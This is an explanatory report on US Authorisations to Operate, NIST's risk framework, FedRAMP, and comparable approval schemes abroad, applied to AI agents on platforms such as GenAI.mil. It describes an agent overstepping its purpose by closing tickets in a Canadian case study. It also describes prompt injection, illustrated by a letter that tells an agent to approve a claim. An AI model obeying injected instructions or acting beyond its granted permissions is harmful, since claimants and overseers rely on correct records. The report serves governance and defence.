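# Authorisation to Operate and the Governance of Large AI Agent Deployments

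## What an Authorisation to Operate is and how it is granted

An Authorisation to Operate (ATO) is a senior US government official's formal decision to let an information system run and to accept the security risk that remains. Federal agencies need one for every system before it goes into service. The official makes the decision after staff have rated the system's sensitivity, chosen safeguards for it and tested them.

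In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) let its staff build more than 100,000 AI agents on a single platform that has an Authorisation to Operate. Whether one signed approval can govern that many agents depends on what the approval covers and how much the official knew about the system when signing it.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes steps towards a goal. The model does this through tools, which are functions it can call to search a file store, send an email, change a database record or run another program. A person sets the goal, the model calls a tool, the result comes back as text, and the model uses that text to choose the next call. This loop creates a security problem, because the model receives its instructions and its reading matter in the same form. An attacker can write instructions into a web page,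 an email or a scanned letter, and an agent that reads the material may carry them out as though its user had given them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. (US agencies that have updated their web pages since an executive order of 29 September 2026 write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

### The legal basis

The underlying duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), whose main requirements are in the U.S. Code section *Federal agency responsibilities*. *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to protect information in proportion to the harm that could follow if someone read, used, altered, disrupted or destroyed it without authority. The duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Agencies must reduce risk cost-effectively "to an acceptable level" and test their safeguards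 at least once a year. The section does not use the phrase "authorization to operate", and Congress left the executive branch to decide who accepts the risk and how.

Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines an ATO as a management decision by a senior federal official to authorise a system's operation and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. The decision rests on an agreed set of security and privacy controls, which are requirements such as keeping a log of who opened which file. When OMB issued the revised circular in July 2016, its notice in the Federal Register (2016) described a move from treating security and privacy as compliance exercises to a continuous programme of managing risk.

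The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37, divides the work into seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. Agencies usually shorten the name to RMF. OMB requires civilian agencies to apply NIST's guidelines but gives them latitude in how they do it, and accepts that two agencies may comply in different ways.

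A separate section of the U.S. Code, *National security systems*, covers systems such as those that command forces or support intelligence work. It gives the agency head a similar duty to protect them. NIST's standards apply to these systems only with the consent of the officials who set policy for them. In practice, the armed forces also use the RMF. Staff from the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies sat on the task force that wrote it, and *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats it as the governing framework for military software approval.

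Named officials were signing to accept the risk of running a system before the RMF was introduced, and they still do. Agencies previously followed "certification and accreditation", in which specialists certified a system by testing its controls and a senior official then accredited it. Howard's *Glossary* reproduces NIST's older definition of accreditation, which matches OMB's definition of an ATO almost word for word but omits privacy controls and the risk to other organisations and the nation. NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010) placed the decision inside a wider cycle covering the whole life of a system. The 2018 revision put more weight on preparation and added privacy and the risks that come with suppliers.

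### From preparation to assessment

Suppose a benefits office wants a document store. Claimants send in forms, medical certificates and bank statements. Staff scan them, and caseworkers search the store when they decide a claim. In this example, the office follows NIST's steps.

In the prepare step, the office assigns roles. A manager becomes the system owner, responsible for building and running the store. The authorising official must be senior enough to understand and accept the risk, and OMB expects that person either to oversee the system's budget or to be responsible for the work it supports. Here, the director of benefits operations takes that role. The choice varies by agency; at CMS, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer is the authorising official. The office also decides how much risk it will tolerate and sets the authorisation boundary, which defines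 the components the decision will cover. Carroll numbers this step zero and attributes much of the later friction to it. A team that does not learn its official's expectations at the start discovers them later, when changing the system costs more.

To categorise the store, the office asks what harm would follow if the store's security failed. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) distinguishes three kinds of failure. A loss of confidentiality is an unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised alteration or destruction, and a loss of availability is an interruption of access to it. The office rates each kind of failure by the size of the expected harm.

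| Rating | Expected harm | Effect on the organisation's work | Effect on money and assets | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Main functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor loss or damage | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Main functions continue, much less effectively | Significant loss or damage | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
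| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more main functions stop | Major loss or damage | Severe or catastrophic harm, involving death or life-threatening injury |

The office rates each type of information separately. It can start from the ratings NIST (2008) recommends for common types. OMB adds that systems holding personal data should generally rate moderate or high for confidentiality. A leak of medical certificates would seriously hurt claimants, and a changed bank account number would send someone's money elsewhere. Losing access to older files for a few days would be a nuisance, but losing access to pending payment decisions for that long would leave people short of rent.

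| Information in the store | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants' files | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment decisions awaiting dispatch | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Public leaflets and blank forms | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| The store as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The last row follows from what NIST calls the high water mark, which gives the system, for each kind of failure, the highest rating of any information in it. Managers can still use their judgement. In one of NIST's examples, the rule gives a power plant's control system a low rating for confidentiality, and the plant's managers raise it to moderate because an intruder could learn how the system works.

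In the standard, NIST acknowledged that running programs, as well as information, need protection, but assumed that the information's ratings would capture the worst case for the whole system, so the programs would not need separate ratings. This shortcut seems reasonable for an archive that people search by hand, but weaker for an agent, whose tools may let it send a letter or start a payment based on what it has read.

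In the select step, the agency chooses its controls, starting from a ready-made set, or baseline. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, comes with baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and the highest of a system's three ratings normally decides which one applies. The benefits office therefore begins with the moderate baseline and tailors it. It might leave out a requirement about wireless equipment that the store does not have, and add a rule that a second person must approve any export of more than 500 files. OMB allows such changes if the agency writes down its reasons and stays within the law. The office can also inherit controls. The department's central login already checks who each user is, so the office can count that control as its own without testing it again.

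The owner records these choices in the security plan. The plan lists the store's security requirements and the controls that meet them, including planned controls, and explains how each control works in this system. A privacy plan does the same for personal information, and an agency may combine the two. During the implement step, engineers configure the store to match the plan and correct the plan wherever they built something different. The plan needs to be accurate because the assessor tests the store against it.

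In the assess step, the office brings in a control assessor. The authorising official decides how independent the assessor must be and approves the assessment plan, or has a representative approve it. The assessor then examines whether each control is in place, works as intended and produces the result the office wanted. This can involve reading configuration records, scanning for known flaws and trying to break into the system. The assessment report contains the findings, the evidence needed to judge how effective the controls are, and recommendations for correcting defects, often with a short summary for the official. NIST treats the findings as a factual record. The owner may attach a reply that disputes them, but the original findings stay unchanged, even after a defect is successfully repaired.

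Suppose the assessor finds three defects in the document store, one of which is that four former employees can still log in. The owner closes their accounts the same afternoon, the assessor tests again, and the updated report includes the results of both tests.

The record of file downloads will take longer to fix. The system overwrites it after 30 days, although the plan requires keeping it for a year, and the office has not yet bought the extra storage needed. This defect goes into the plan of action and milestones, the list of weaknesses that the agency still intends to fix. Each entry gives the task, the money or people it needs, the intermediate milestones and a completion date.

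The remaining defect is that search results show file titles to caseworkers who are not involved in the claim. A title such as "oncology letter" can reveal a claimant's illness. Fixing this would mean rebuilding the search function, and the owner proposes to leave the defect unfixed. If the authorising official agrees, it becomes part of the residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Under NIST's rules, an accepted defect needs no entry in the plan of action, which lists weaknesses to be fixed, but it stays in the assessment report and staff continue to monitor it. Anyone who reads only the plan of action will therefore miss the defects the official has accepted.

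### What the official signs

In the authorise step, the owner sends the director a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, the plan of action and a summary. The director reviews it with the agency's security officer and, because the store holds personal data, its privacy official, and can question the assessor or the owner. OMB describes risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept and asks the official to weigh security and privacy against the needs of the work, so two careful officials could reach different decisions on the same package.

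The decision document is much shorter than the package that supports it. It contains the decision, the terms and conditions, an expiry date or a schedule of reviews, and any events that should prompt an earlier review. By signing it, the official takes responsibility for judging that the risk of running this system, with these controls and known defects, is acceptable. In a template from the IRS, the US tax authority, the official authorises the system for three years and may change the end date if security concerns grow.

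The director of benefits operations might grant a three-year authorisation on two conditions. Staff must copy the download record to another server every week until the new storage arrives, and nobody may connect the store to another system without the director's approval. OMB already requires the authorising official to approve such connections.

Every authorisation in NIST's scheme comes with terms, light or severe, so approval with conditions is not a separate category. Under severe terms, an official may let a system run for a few weeks so that engineers can test it in live use before all its controls are ready. The official can then limit the number of users and the hours of operation, order closer monitoring, or switch off every function that does not need a live test. Officials used to call this an interim authority to test.

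The official denies authorisation after finding the risk unacceptable and seeing no immediate way to reduce it. A new system then stays out of service, and staff must halt a system that is already running. The owner works with the official, or the official's representative, to revise the plan of action to correct the defects. An official can rescind an authorisation if the owner breaks its terms or violates federal policy. NIST mentions failure to maintain effective monitoring as possible grounds.

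There are two further decisions for shared services. One approves controls that other systems will inherit. The other, an authorisation to use, lets an agency rely on the package that another organisation has produced. An official of the agency must still review that package and sign, and bears the same responsibility as if the agency had done the work itself.

Only federal government personnel can serve as authorising officials, which excludes the contractor who built the document store and the company that hosts it. The director may appoint a representative to approve the assessment plan, analyse the risk and deal with the owner, but NIST states that the authorising official cannot delegate explicit acceptance of the risk to anyone else in the organisation. The assessor reports defects but has no authority to waive them. An agency may add its chief information officer or privacy official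 as a second signatory. If the authorising official and the privacy official cannot agree on how to protect personal data, the head of the agency decides.

Acceptance of the risk is also tied to the person who signed the decision, not to their post. When the director of benefits operations retires, the successor has to read the current authorisation package and, if willing to accept the risk it describes, sign a new decision. Otherwise, the successor can set new terms for the rest of the authorisation period or start a new review.

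### After the signature

The monitor step lasts as long as the system does. Staff at the benefits office re-test controls on a schedule, record changes to the store, assess how each change affects its security, and report to the director, who checks that the owner is keeping to the conditions. FISMA requires yearly testing, but OMB allows staff to test a different subset of controls each year, on the assumption that the first authorisation covered them all. Progress on the plan of action must also be reported regularly, at least quarterly in the IRS template.

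A significant change, which OMB defines as one likely to affect the system's security or privacy, can require another full or partial review of the store. If continuous monitoring is good enough, an agency may drop the expiry date and keep the authorisation in force based on continuing evidence. NIST and OMB call this ongoing authorisation.

### Secure, acceptable and good at its job

An ATO is a decision that the risk of operating a system is acceptable. Whether the system is secure and whether it does its job well are separate questions, though people outside the process often take an ATO as a certificate of quality.

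The assessor looks only at security, and covers only part of it. A clean report means that the controls in the plan worked when tested, but it gives little assurance against threats that nobody considered when choosing those controls. Carroll doubts that assessments achieve even this much. She argues that assessors rarely understand the newest commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the RMF all at once, and that the result is "compliance theater". Her evidence comes from government documents, congressional testimony, earlier research and practitioners' experience. It is enough to take the complaint seriously, but it cannot establish how many assessments the complaint applies to.

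The official decides whether the risk is acceptable, and that decision can be more lenient or stricter than the assessor's findings suggest. The document store gets its ATO despite two known defects. A system whose controls all work might still be refused one if a breach would do too much harm to justify the agency's modest use of it. The official should also weigh the harm that refusal or delay could cause. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software whose fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's account, but it illustrates why NIST tells officials to weigh the mission rather than to minimise risk.

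A risk is also acceptable only for a particular use. Carroll explains that the process evaluates people, procedures and technology together, for one mission. Deploying the same software for another mission, with other people and procedures, currently requires a separate ATO, though program managers and contractors commonly assume that an existing approval covers them.

The procedure largely does not cover how well the system does its job. OMB's definition of adequate security includes systems that "operate effectively", but the assessor's task is to test security and privacy controls. If the store's search function misses one medical certificate in five, caseworkers will turn down valid claims, and the assessor may have nothing to report. The agency has to find such faults in other ways, for example through acceptance testing or user complaints.

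An agent makes the three questions harder to separate. Suppose the benefits office adds an agent that reads incoming letters and updates the claim record, and a claimant includes a line in tiny print telling it to mark the claim as approved. The agent complies, using a valid account with permission to change the record, and the log shows the change correctly. The login and logging controls have worked just as the assessor found, but the claim record is wrong. The store has lost integrity by NIST's definition, and the agent has done its job badly by any ordinary standard. The director could have knowingly accepted this risk only if the package described the agent and what it could change.

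## Comparable approval processes in other programmes and countries

The benefits office in the earlier example built and tested its own document store. Many agencies would instead rent one from a cloud provider, which may sell the same service to dozens of others. If every customer inspected the same data centres and vetted the same engineers, they would repeat each other's work. Several governments therefore assess a cloud service once and share the results. In the US, Australia and Canada, each organisation that uses the service must still decide whether to accept the risk. Britain has moved away from formal security approval and instead holds the people who build and own a service responsible for its security.

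### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's scheme for assessing cloud services. A provider submits a package of security evidence, and once FedRAMP has certified the service, any agency can reuse that package. US law also requires an agency to presume that the assessment is adequate for its own ATO, which FedRAMP calls the presumption of adequacy. This applies only if the agency's system is no more sensitive than the level the assessment covered and the provider keeps up the required monitoring.

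The presumption applies only to the assessment. FedRAMP certifies the service, but the agency's authorising official must still decide whether to accept the risk of the agency's particular use of it. That use includes the information the agency stores, the settings it chooses, the systems it connects and the controls it must run itself. Suppose the benefits office and a national museum rent the same certified document store. The provider's encryption protects both equally well, but a leak would expose medical certificates at the benefits office and only unreleased exhibition leaflets at the museum. Only the benefits office has to decide whether to connect the store to a payment system, and the provider could not have assessed that connection in advance.

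Under FedRAMP, the agency's official authorises the agency's own system, which uses a cloud service as one component. FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue an ATO for the cloud service alone. The security plan should describe what the agency configures, runs or inherits, without copying the provider's package. FedRAMP also advises agencies to define the work, the users, the data flows and any prohibited uses before they look at a provider's controls.

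Rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued on 24 June make much of this binding. An agency must complete the ATO process for any system that uses a certified service and send FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter. It must also read the provider's configuration guide and set the relevant security settings. It may ask the provider questions, but it cannot demand evidence beyond the standard package unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This limit spares providers a different questionnaire from every customer, but it could hamper an official who wants test results, missing from the standard package, on how well a provider's agent-building tool resists prompt injection.

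FedRAMP cites a March 2026 report from the council of federal inspectors general that describes many cases in which agencies failed to meet their responsibilities when using cloud services.

### The 20x redesign

FedRAMP has been rebuilding its approval process under the name 20x since early 2025, and now plans to update its rules every year. The older type of certification, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue and relies on long written explanations of how a provider meets each control. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Time for a Change*, the Consolidated Rules for 2026 replace much of that text with short statements of the required outcome and largely leave providers to define and justify their own methods. According to the news site FedScoop, the rules also favour automation, so that a certification package changes whenever the service does.

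Under 20x, providers can start with a light certification and move up, which FedRAMP (2026) presents as a way to invest more in assurance as agencies show more interest. Class A corresponds to the pilot level, Class B to low impact and Class C to moderate impact. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) scheduled the first Class A applications for 3 August 2026 and the first for Classes B and C for 31 August. FedScoop reported that a pilot for Class D, the high-impact class, would follow between October 2026 and March 2027. Agencies should not use a Class A service for longer than 12 months unless its provider is seeking a higher class.

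The two types of certification will overlap, because FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 certifications until 11 June 2027 and keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028. An authorising official in late 2026 may therefore receive either a traditional package or one that the provider updates automatically. The newer kind should give the official more current evidence about the provider, but it cannot cover agents that the agency's own staff build.

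Neither FedRAMP's guidance on using certified services nor its 2026 rules for agencies mention AI agents. An agent that staff build on a certified service consists largely of the agency's own settings, permissions and connections, so under FedRAMP's division of responsibility the agency is mainly responsible for the agent's risk.

### Australia

Australia has borrowed a good deal from the American process, including the term "authorisation to operate". The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes an Information Security Manual whose six-step framework draws on NIST's. The Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) assigns the authorisation decision to each organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate. For top secret systems, the head of the Directorate or a delegate decides.

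An Australian security chief probably understands the threats better and has less to gain from a quick launch than an American official who answers for the system's budget or its work. However, the security chief may be a worse judge of how much a delay would harm the public.

The authorising officer approves the choice of controls before engineers implement them, and decides whether to authorise the whole system after the assessment. If the risk is acceptable, the officer grants an ongoing authorisation. Otherwise, the officer can refuse, or allow the system to run with fewer functions or until a set date while the owner improves it. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cyber security roles* (2026), owners report on each system's security at least once a year. Events that may call for a new review include a major incident, a new threat, a major change to the system's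 architecture and a control that works less well than planned.

Independent assessors from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) identify a system's strengths and weaknesses for the authorising officer, who then decides whether to authorise it (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). An organisation may use its own assessors for systems up to secret level. *Guidelines for procurement and outsourcing* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) requires cloud services at those levels to have an IRAP assessment at least every 24 months, and each customer must still authorise the service for its own use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) has warned that cloud technology "resists traditional point-in-time assessments". The difficulty is greater for AI services, because a provider might replace the underlying model several times in two years.

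The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) added a group of controls for agents. These recommend that organisations give every agent its own identity and only the tools it needs, log each tool call, and treat outside content as untrusted. An agent working for a user should be able to do only what the user's access and the agent's own permissions both allow. The Directorate also tightened an older control. It had advised organisations to make AI applications flag risky actions for approval, and let each organisation define what counted as risky. It now recommends that a person approve every sensitive or high-impact action before the application carries it out.

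Organisations should also keep a register that records each agent's owner, business purpose, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and data sources. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system access* (2026) explains that staff can create agents quickly and often do so outside the usual process for deploying software. Without a register, an organisation cannot find unauthorised or abandoned agents.

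These controls do not require a separate authorisation for each agent. An authorising officer could approve a platform because its register is well kept, without reading any of the entries, and an agent that a caseworker adds later would seldom count as a major change in architecture. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets standards for government technology, published further requirements on 4 June in its *Agentic AI addendum* (2026). The section covering the whole life of a system tells agencies to make a person accountable for agents' decisions and to maintain human oversight, but the addendum does not create an approval for individual agents either. The Directorate has also issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with other countries' cyber agencies.

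### Canada

Canadian departments use a process called security assessment and authorisation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Guidance on cloud security assessment and authorization* (2020) separates the provider's controls from the department's. Assessors examine both before the department authorises the service. The department then monitors the service and maintains the authorisation.

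The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security runs a shared programme for the provider's half of the assessment, described in its *Cloud security assessment program*. The Centre leads the assessment of services that most departments will use, such as Microsoft 365, and issues a report that they can all reuse. If one department buys specialised software, that department leads the assessment using the Centre's method, and the Centre checks the work. The programme covers sensitive information up to Protected B, but not classified systems. For now, its outside assessors all come from companies with FedRAMP accreditation, so the American and Canadian programmes use some of the same assessors. Each department must still assess and authorise its own use of any service.

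The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the most detailed advice on ownership of agents. Under the guide, departments should name an accountable person for each agent, restrict the data and tools it can use, and start with read-only access where possible. Staff should reassess the risks whenever an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. If the accountable person leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over.

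One of the guide's case studies shows why reassessment must look beyond the agent's written purpose. A department wants an agent only to draft replies to the public, but some reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as closed. During a busy period the agent starts closing cases, and some people receive incomplete service. The guide recommends denying the agent permission to change a case's status and pausing it automatically if it tries. The failure is plausible, but the guide names no department and gives no figures to indicate how common it is.

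The guide also distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from suggesting meeting times to rescheduling meetings unprompted, but it does not set a different approval for each level. It does not mention security assessment and authorisation either, so a department must decide for itself when an owner's reassessment should go back to the official who authorised the system.

### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in 2023 that it was ending accreditation, its formal approval of a system's security. Under accreditation, teams often added security at the end of a project, according to *Secure by Design* (2023), a blog post from Defence Digital, the ministry's technology organisation. The new approach makes senior owners and delivery teams accountable for building secure systems from the start.

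UK Government Security's *Secure by Design Policy* requires each central government organisation to make a senior leader, such as the service owner, accountable for managing a service's cyber risks during its delivery. That person must be able to see the main risk decisions and must receive regular evidence that the controls work. The service's team reviews outside products before using them, assesses how each change would affect security before making it, and records any remaining risk.

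The UK government still has a checkpoint, but as part of its control of public spending. According to UK Government Security's *Questions about Secure by Design*, a project team answers questions in a self-assessment tracker, which calculates a low, medium or high confidence rating. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology checks the result when the team seeks spending approval. Teams with a low rating do not get approval. Those with a medium rating must discuss the gaps with the department's specialists and may receive conditional approval.

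The policy and its published questions and answers contain no rule specific to agents. AI services must follow the Secure by Design principles, and UK Government Security lists adding AI to a digital platform as a possible example of a significant change, which would make the policy apply. Each department defines "significant" for itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Insights* (2026) contains general advice on kinds of agents and their use.

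| | US, with FedRAMP | Australia | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of approval | FedRAMP certifies the cloud service; the agency authorises its own system | Each system, including the organisation's use of a cloud service | The department's use of the cloud service | Spending on a new or significantly changed service |
| Signatory | The agency's authorising official | The chief information security officer; the head of the Signals Directorate for top secret systems | The department | No official signs to accept the risk; a senior owner is accountable |
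| End of approval | On the official's terms; normally within 12 months for a Class A service | No end date unless the officer sets one; cloud assessments at least every 24 months | The department maintains it through continuous monitoring | No fixed term; projects seek funding for each phase |
| Trigger for a new review | A significant change, or serious concerns about the provider's reports | A major incident or redesign, new threats, weak controls or changed policy | Findings from monitoring; for agents, new tools, data, permissions or scope | A significant change, as the department defines it |
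| Software built on an approved service | Part of the agency's system and its ATO | Part of the organisation's system; agents also go in a register | The department assesses its own part | The owner applies the principles if the work is in scope |

### Continuing responsibility or a single signature

The British emphasis on owners is attractive for agents because they can change without anyone rebuilding them. A caseworker may give an agent access to another folder, a colleague may edit its instructions, or the provider may replace its model. An official who signed the authorisation in March knew only what the agent was like then. An owner who has to assess every change beforehand should have more current knowledge of the agent, and is more likely to know, for example, that it reads letters from strangers.

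The American and Australian processes differ less from the British one in this respect than the phrase "single signature" suggests, because both require monitoring after approval and allow the official to withdraw it. The larger difference is that a British service can start without anyone outside the project formally accepting its risk. The central team checks projects but relies largely on their own answers. A service owner under pressure to clear a backlog of claims has a reason to judge an agent generously if it clears them quickly. An American authorising official is also responsible for the work and may feel the same pressure, but at least has an assessor's report that the owner cannot rewrite.

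British scrutiny is also tied to projects and spending, so it suits small agents poorly. Suppose a caseworker in a British benefits office spends an afternoon building an agent that reads letters and updates claims, on a platform the department already pays for. The caseworker requests no funding, so there is no spending check. The policy excludes services in operation and routine maintenance, and applies to the new agent only if it counts as a significant change and falls within the spending controls. Its continuous assurance could therefore miss the kind of software that changes most often.

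It is too early to judge the British approach by its results. The Government Digital Service, which oversees it, is still collecting evidence on whether departments follow the principles and whether security improves.

For agents, continuing responsibility works better than a signature alone, but it has to be assigned for each agent. Canada's guide requires a named owner who reassesses the agent when its powers change, and Australia's register would let an organisation check that every agent has an owner. A separate official is still valuable when an agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. In the benefits office, a manager could reasonably own an agent that only summarises letters, but before the agent gains the power to change a claim, someone who is not responsible for the backlog should be able to refuse permission.

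## System boundaries, inherited controls and the agents on GenAI.mil

When someone adds an agent to a system that already has an ATO, the agency has to establish whether the ATO covers the agent. That depends on where the agency drew the authorisation boundary and what it borrowed from other systems and officials when it wrote the authorisation package. This borrowing takes several forms, which practitioners often confuse, and each leaves different work still to be done.

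### What one system can borrow from another

NIST's authorisation boundary marks what one decision covers, and it excludes any connected system that has its own authorisation. The boundary of the benefits office's document store therefore includes the search program, the database and the server they run on, but not the department's central login, which another official has authorised. Agencies have considerable freedom in drawing the boundary, but NIST warns that a very wide one makes a system too complicated to assess properly and that very narrow ones create many separate authorisation packages. The choice can also determine which official signs. Carroll gives the example of a building-monitoring system on an Air Force base, which could belong to the official for civil engineering, the official for security forces, or both.

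A common control is a safeguard that one organisation runs for several systems, such as a firewall, a logging service or the guards at a data centre. A system that relies on a common control inherits it, as with the document store and the central login.

Many controls are partly inherited and partly local. The central login can establish that a user is a particular caseworker, but only the store can control which claims that caseworker may open. NIST calls these hybrid controls, and the owner has to build and prove the local part. Inherited evidence also goes out of date. In the running example in Carroll's paper, the manager of a military drone programme copies the assessment reports of several cloud services into the programme's own package by hand. These copies are not updated when assessors later re-examine the services.

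Reciprocity lets one organisation use another's assessment evidence without necessarily inheriting its protections. Carroll quotes the formal definition, an agreement among organisations "to accept each other's security assessments", to reuse resources, or to share information on the strength of an assessment. If the pensions office has already tested the same document-store software, the benefits office can read the test report instead of repeating the test, but it still runs its own server and its own official still signs the authorisation. FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy is a form of reciprocity.

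Reciprocity works badly within the military. An Air Force official's authorisation does not extend to the Army, and Carroll finds three reasons why the Army's official may get little use from it. Officials ask for different controls and documents even when the systems are similar. Packages are hard to find, and the original official must approve access to each one by hand. No one rewards an official for reusing a colleague's work. In the drone example, an Army official who prefers other controls and another method of assessment rejects the Air Force package, so the manager builds a new one.

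Under a type authorisation, copies of a system inherit the approval itself. The official approves a standard version and the conditions for installing it, and every identical copy may then run wherever those conditions hold. For example, if 400 benefits offices each receive the same scanning kiosk, one approval can cover them all, provided that each office connects its kiosk to an approved network and adds no other software. The copies must be identical in the respects that matter for security, and it is not obvious that agents with different instructions and data meet this condition.

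| Term | What passes between systems or organisations | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation boundary | Nothing; it marks which components one decision covers | Whether a new component belongs inside |
| Common control | A safeguard that one provider runs for several systems | Whether the safeguard is strong enough for all of them |
| Inheritance | The protection that the safeguard gives | How the receiving system will meet its own share |
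| Reciprocity | Another organisation's evidence | Whether the risk is acceptable in the new setting |
| Type authorisation | The official's decision | Whether each copy and each site meets the conditions |

### How much a platform can supply

Carroll describes a platform as a computing environment that the government has already assessed and authorised, so that programmes can build on it without certifying their own digital foundation. The armed forces run several, including the Air Force's Platform One and the Navy's Black Pearl, and companies such as Palantir run others. These platforms inherit controls from the cloud services beneath them. Carroll finds that a platform can automatically satisfy more than 80% of the controls required for an application designed to run on it. Most military systems face several hundred controls. An application with 300 would have fewer than 60 left to satisfy.

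That is a large saving, but the figure is a count of requirements, not a measure of risk. Locking a server room or encrypting a disk counts as much as controlling who may change a claimant's bank account number. A platform can most easily supply the controls that are the same for every tenant. The remaining controls tend to concern what the application does with its information, which is where tenants differ most. The figure applies to software built for the platform, so a commercial product moved there later may inherit fewer controls.

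Carroll's rule that the same software needs another ATO for another mission follows from this, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the mission even when the platform's contribution stays the same. She says people misread some approvals as blanket permission, including an entry on a list of approved software and the department's provisional authorisation for a cloud service.

### Platform One and the Certificate to Field

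Although Platform One has its own authorisations, each application also needs a Certificate to Field before it goes live. Platform One's *Your Path to a CtF* describes the certificate as "the application-level authorization to operate in a specific environment". Applications that use real data in a test environment need one too. A certificate lasts one year.

The developers first file a list of team members, a diagram of the application's architecture and a description of each pipeline (the automated sequence that tests, packages and releases the code). They also need a signed privacy assessment. The Air Force Privacy Office must sign it if the application handles personal information; otherwise the local command can. The samples in Platform One's *CTF Documentation Examples* include an authorisation boundary diagram for a single application, the application's own ratings for confidentiality,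 integrity and availability, and the name of its authorising official.

Platform One's *Certificate to Field Technical Execution Guide* sets out what the application must then show:

- Automated tests exercise at least 80% of the code.
- Scans find no flaw of medium severity or worse in the team's own code, and no major flaw in the libraries it borrows.
- The code contains no passwords or other secrets.
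- Users sign in through the platform's own login service.
- The architecture diagram shows every connection to another system and how data flows across it.

After that, the team works through a list of security tasks that correspond to NIST's controls. Tasks tagged "platform" or "pipeline" need no answer from the team because the application inherits those controls. For every other task, the developers explain how the application meets the requirement and how they tested it. A cybersecurity tester logs in and checks some of the answers. Finally, the team presents its case to the platform's chief information security officer. If known flaws remain, the team must bring a plan for reducing them.

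The team goes through the process again after a year, or sooner if there is a major new version. Platform One's *CAT FAQ & Abbreviations* lists the usual causes of an early renewal as a changed architecture, a new pipeline, or a new or altered connection to an outside system. Platform One treats the renewal as a new authorisation. Extending a valid certificate to a classified network counts only as an amendment, but the security chief and the authorising official must still approve it.

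Renewals may be less demanding in practice than on paper. A team has to write a fresh comment on every security task, but Platform One accepts a comment saying that last year's still applies. The cybersecurity staff who validate an application are also responsible for advocating for its developers when they run into obstacles. Both arrangements keep work moving but could make a second review less strict. Even so, someone with authority to refuse has looked at each application, what it connects to and what data it holds.

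### The Navy's RAISE process

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Development Security Operations (DevSecOps) Guidance* (2020) approved a process called Rapid Assess and Incorporate Software Engineering, or RAISE. Under RAISE, the Navy certifies a development environment and authorises the applications that teams build and run inside it, without certifying each application separately. The process drew on the Air Force's earlier experiments, according to the Navy's January 2020 order introducing it. The Navy has said that the command that developed RAISE wanted to shorten an approval process that took six to 12 months. From January 2021, teams writing or upgrading software for certain shipboard networks had to use RAISE.

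The current version, RAISE 2.0, dates from November 2022 and covers software that arrives in containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same on any suitable machine. A platform first obtains an ATO for the controls that others will inherit, and then qualifies as a "RAISE Platform of Choice". The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) says that an application's owner can use such a platform without a separate RMF record or ATO, and that the process is for applications with low residual risk.

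Anchore sells scanning software for RAISE, but its summary of the remaining duties cites the numbered requirements in the Navy's own guide. According to the summary, the owner must still get every release through the platform's security gates, which are automatic checks that can block it. The owner must also keep the application's security configuration guides up to date, store its scan results, and fix or reduce the effect of any flaw of high severity or worse within 21 days of a scan finding it. The platform's operators must test the platform by attacking it, keep a copy of every container image in use, and present a combined report on the flaws in all RAISE applications at a quarterly review.

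Under RAISE, an application therefore needs no ATO of its own but still needs its own assessment. It joins the platform's authorisation only after passing its checks, and the authorising official continues to receive updates on it in the platform's reviews. The Department of Defense recognises this arrangement more widely. *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, from the office of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO), treats software that a team builds in an authorised "software factory" and runs inside the factory's boundary as one of two standard cases for continuous authorisation.

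Both precedents assume a team of developers and code that a scanner can read, but an agent that consists mainly of a paragraph of English has very little code to scan.

### GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

The Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI tools through one site, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *Gemini for Government* that the site was meant for more than three million civilian and military personnel and that a million had used it within little more than a month. Five of the six military branches have made GenAI.mil their main AI platform for office work.

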